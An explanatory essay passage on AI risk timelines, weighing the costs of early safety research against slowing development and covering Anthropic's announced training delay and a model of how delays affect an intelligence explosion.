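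This calculation doesn't use the median date. The 80 percent could fall mostly in the 2030s or the 2070s without changing the table, as long as damage counts equally whenever it happens. So a forecaster who expects AI in 2045 may have as much reason to start now as one who expects it in 2032, if both see a real chance of danger around 2030.

A safeguard that takes three years to build can't help with the 10 percent chance of danger within three years. Only quick measures can, such as cutting off access to a model or delaying a training run, and these may cost far more than research. Suppose slowing AI would cost $200 billion in lost benefits and prevent $400 billion of damage if the danger came soon enough for the slowdown to matter. Slowing AI would be worthwhile only if the chance of that were above 50 percent. So the same forecast can justify early research without justifying a slowdown.

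Much of the disagreement about slowing down therefore concerns the size of the loss. Someone mainly worried about cyberattacks might accept $1 trillion as reasonable. For someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, that figure is far too small, and even a 1 percent chance of that outcome might justify an expensive delay.

### The case for waiting

Waiting has advantages besides saving money. Researchers learn from each generation of models, and work on today's systems may not apply to the ones that become dangerous. Governments find it hard to repeal rules written for the wrong technology. A company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. People learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms, and a public that accepts a costly pause in 2027 may refuse another in 2028, when it might matter more.

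These are good reasons to delay expensive or irreversible measures, but weak reasons to delay preparing them. They also justify waiting only until some definite point. Yudkowsky, borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. He accepted that some of the work might sensibly begin later, but thought anyone who proposed waiting should have a schedule for what to start and when. He suspected that people without one were just putting the work off.

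In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives a test for plans made without a date. A plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes that it will and has no fallback. A government that schedules its first inspection for 2029 fails this test, and so does a research group that spends all its money in one year.

Christiano argues for slowing down now, so that companies and governments have time to develop the security, oversight and rules they would need to stop later. An open letter that Kilo describes calls on the US government to support an international effort to build and test the means of slowing automated AI development, but doesn't call for using them yet. The letter's approach avoids slowing development unnecessarily if the danger is far off, but it may be too slow if the danger is close. With either approach, a later slowdown would take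 less time to arrange, so people could wait for better evidence before ordering one.

### Anthropic's pacing measures

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

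In December forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be this small because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, which makes the delayed run more productive, and because other companies can keep training. But the estimate doesn't include the security and alignment work that Anthropic can do in those six weeks. If the company finishes a safeguard before training a model that needs it, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

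The 14-day wait would slow a fast loop more than a slow one. If a generation of models takes three months, the wait adds about 15 percent. If a generation took two weeks, the wait would double its length. However, the wait would not keep growth gradual. When Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the growth equation, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles at regular intervals. With a three-month delay and their central value of r, the interval is 6.4 months. By the same formula, a 14-day delay gives an interval of about 30 days, so software that had become a hundred times as good would be ten thousand times as good a month later.

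Moving AI researchers from capabilities to safety would delay the explosion much longer. In the smooth version of the model, the explosion comes after about 17 months if AI works only on capabilities, and after about 44 months if half of the AI workforce works on safety. Business Today reported that about 12 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI-driven research in one week of July 2026 went to safety.
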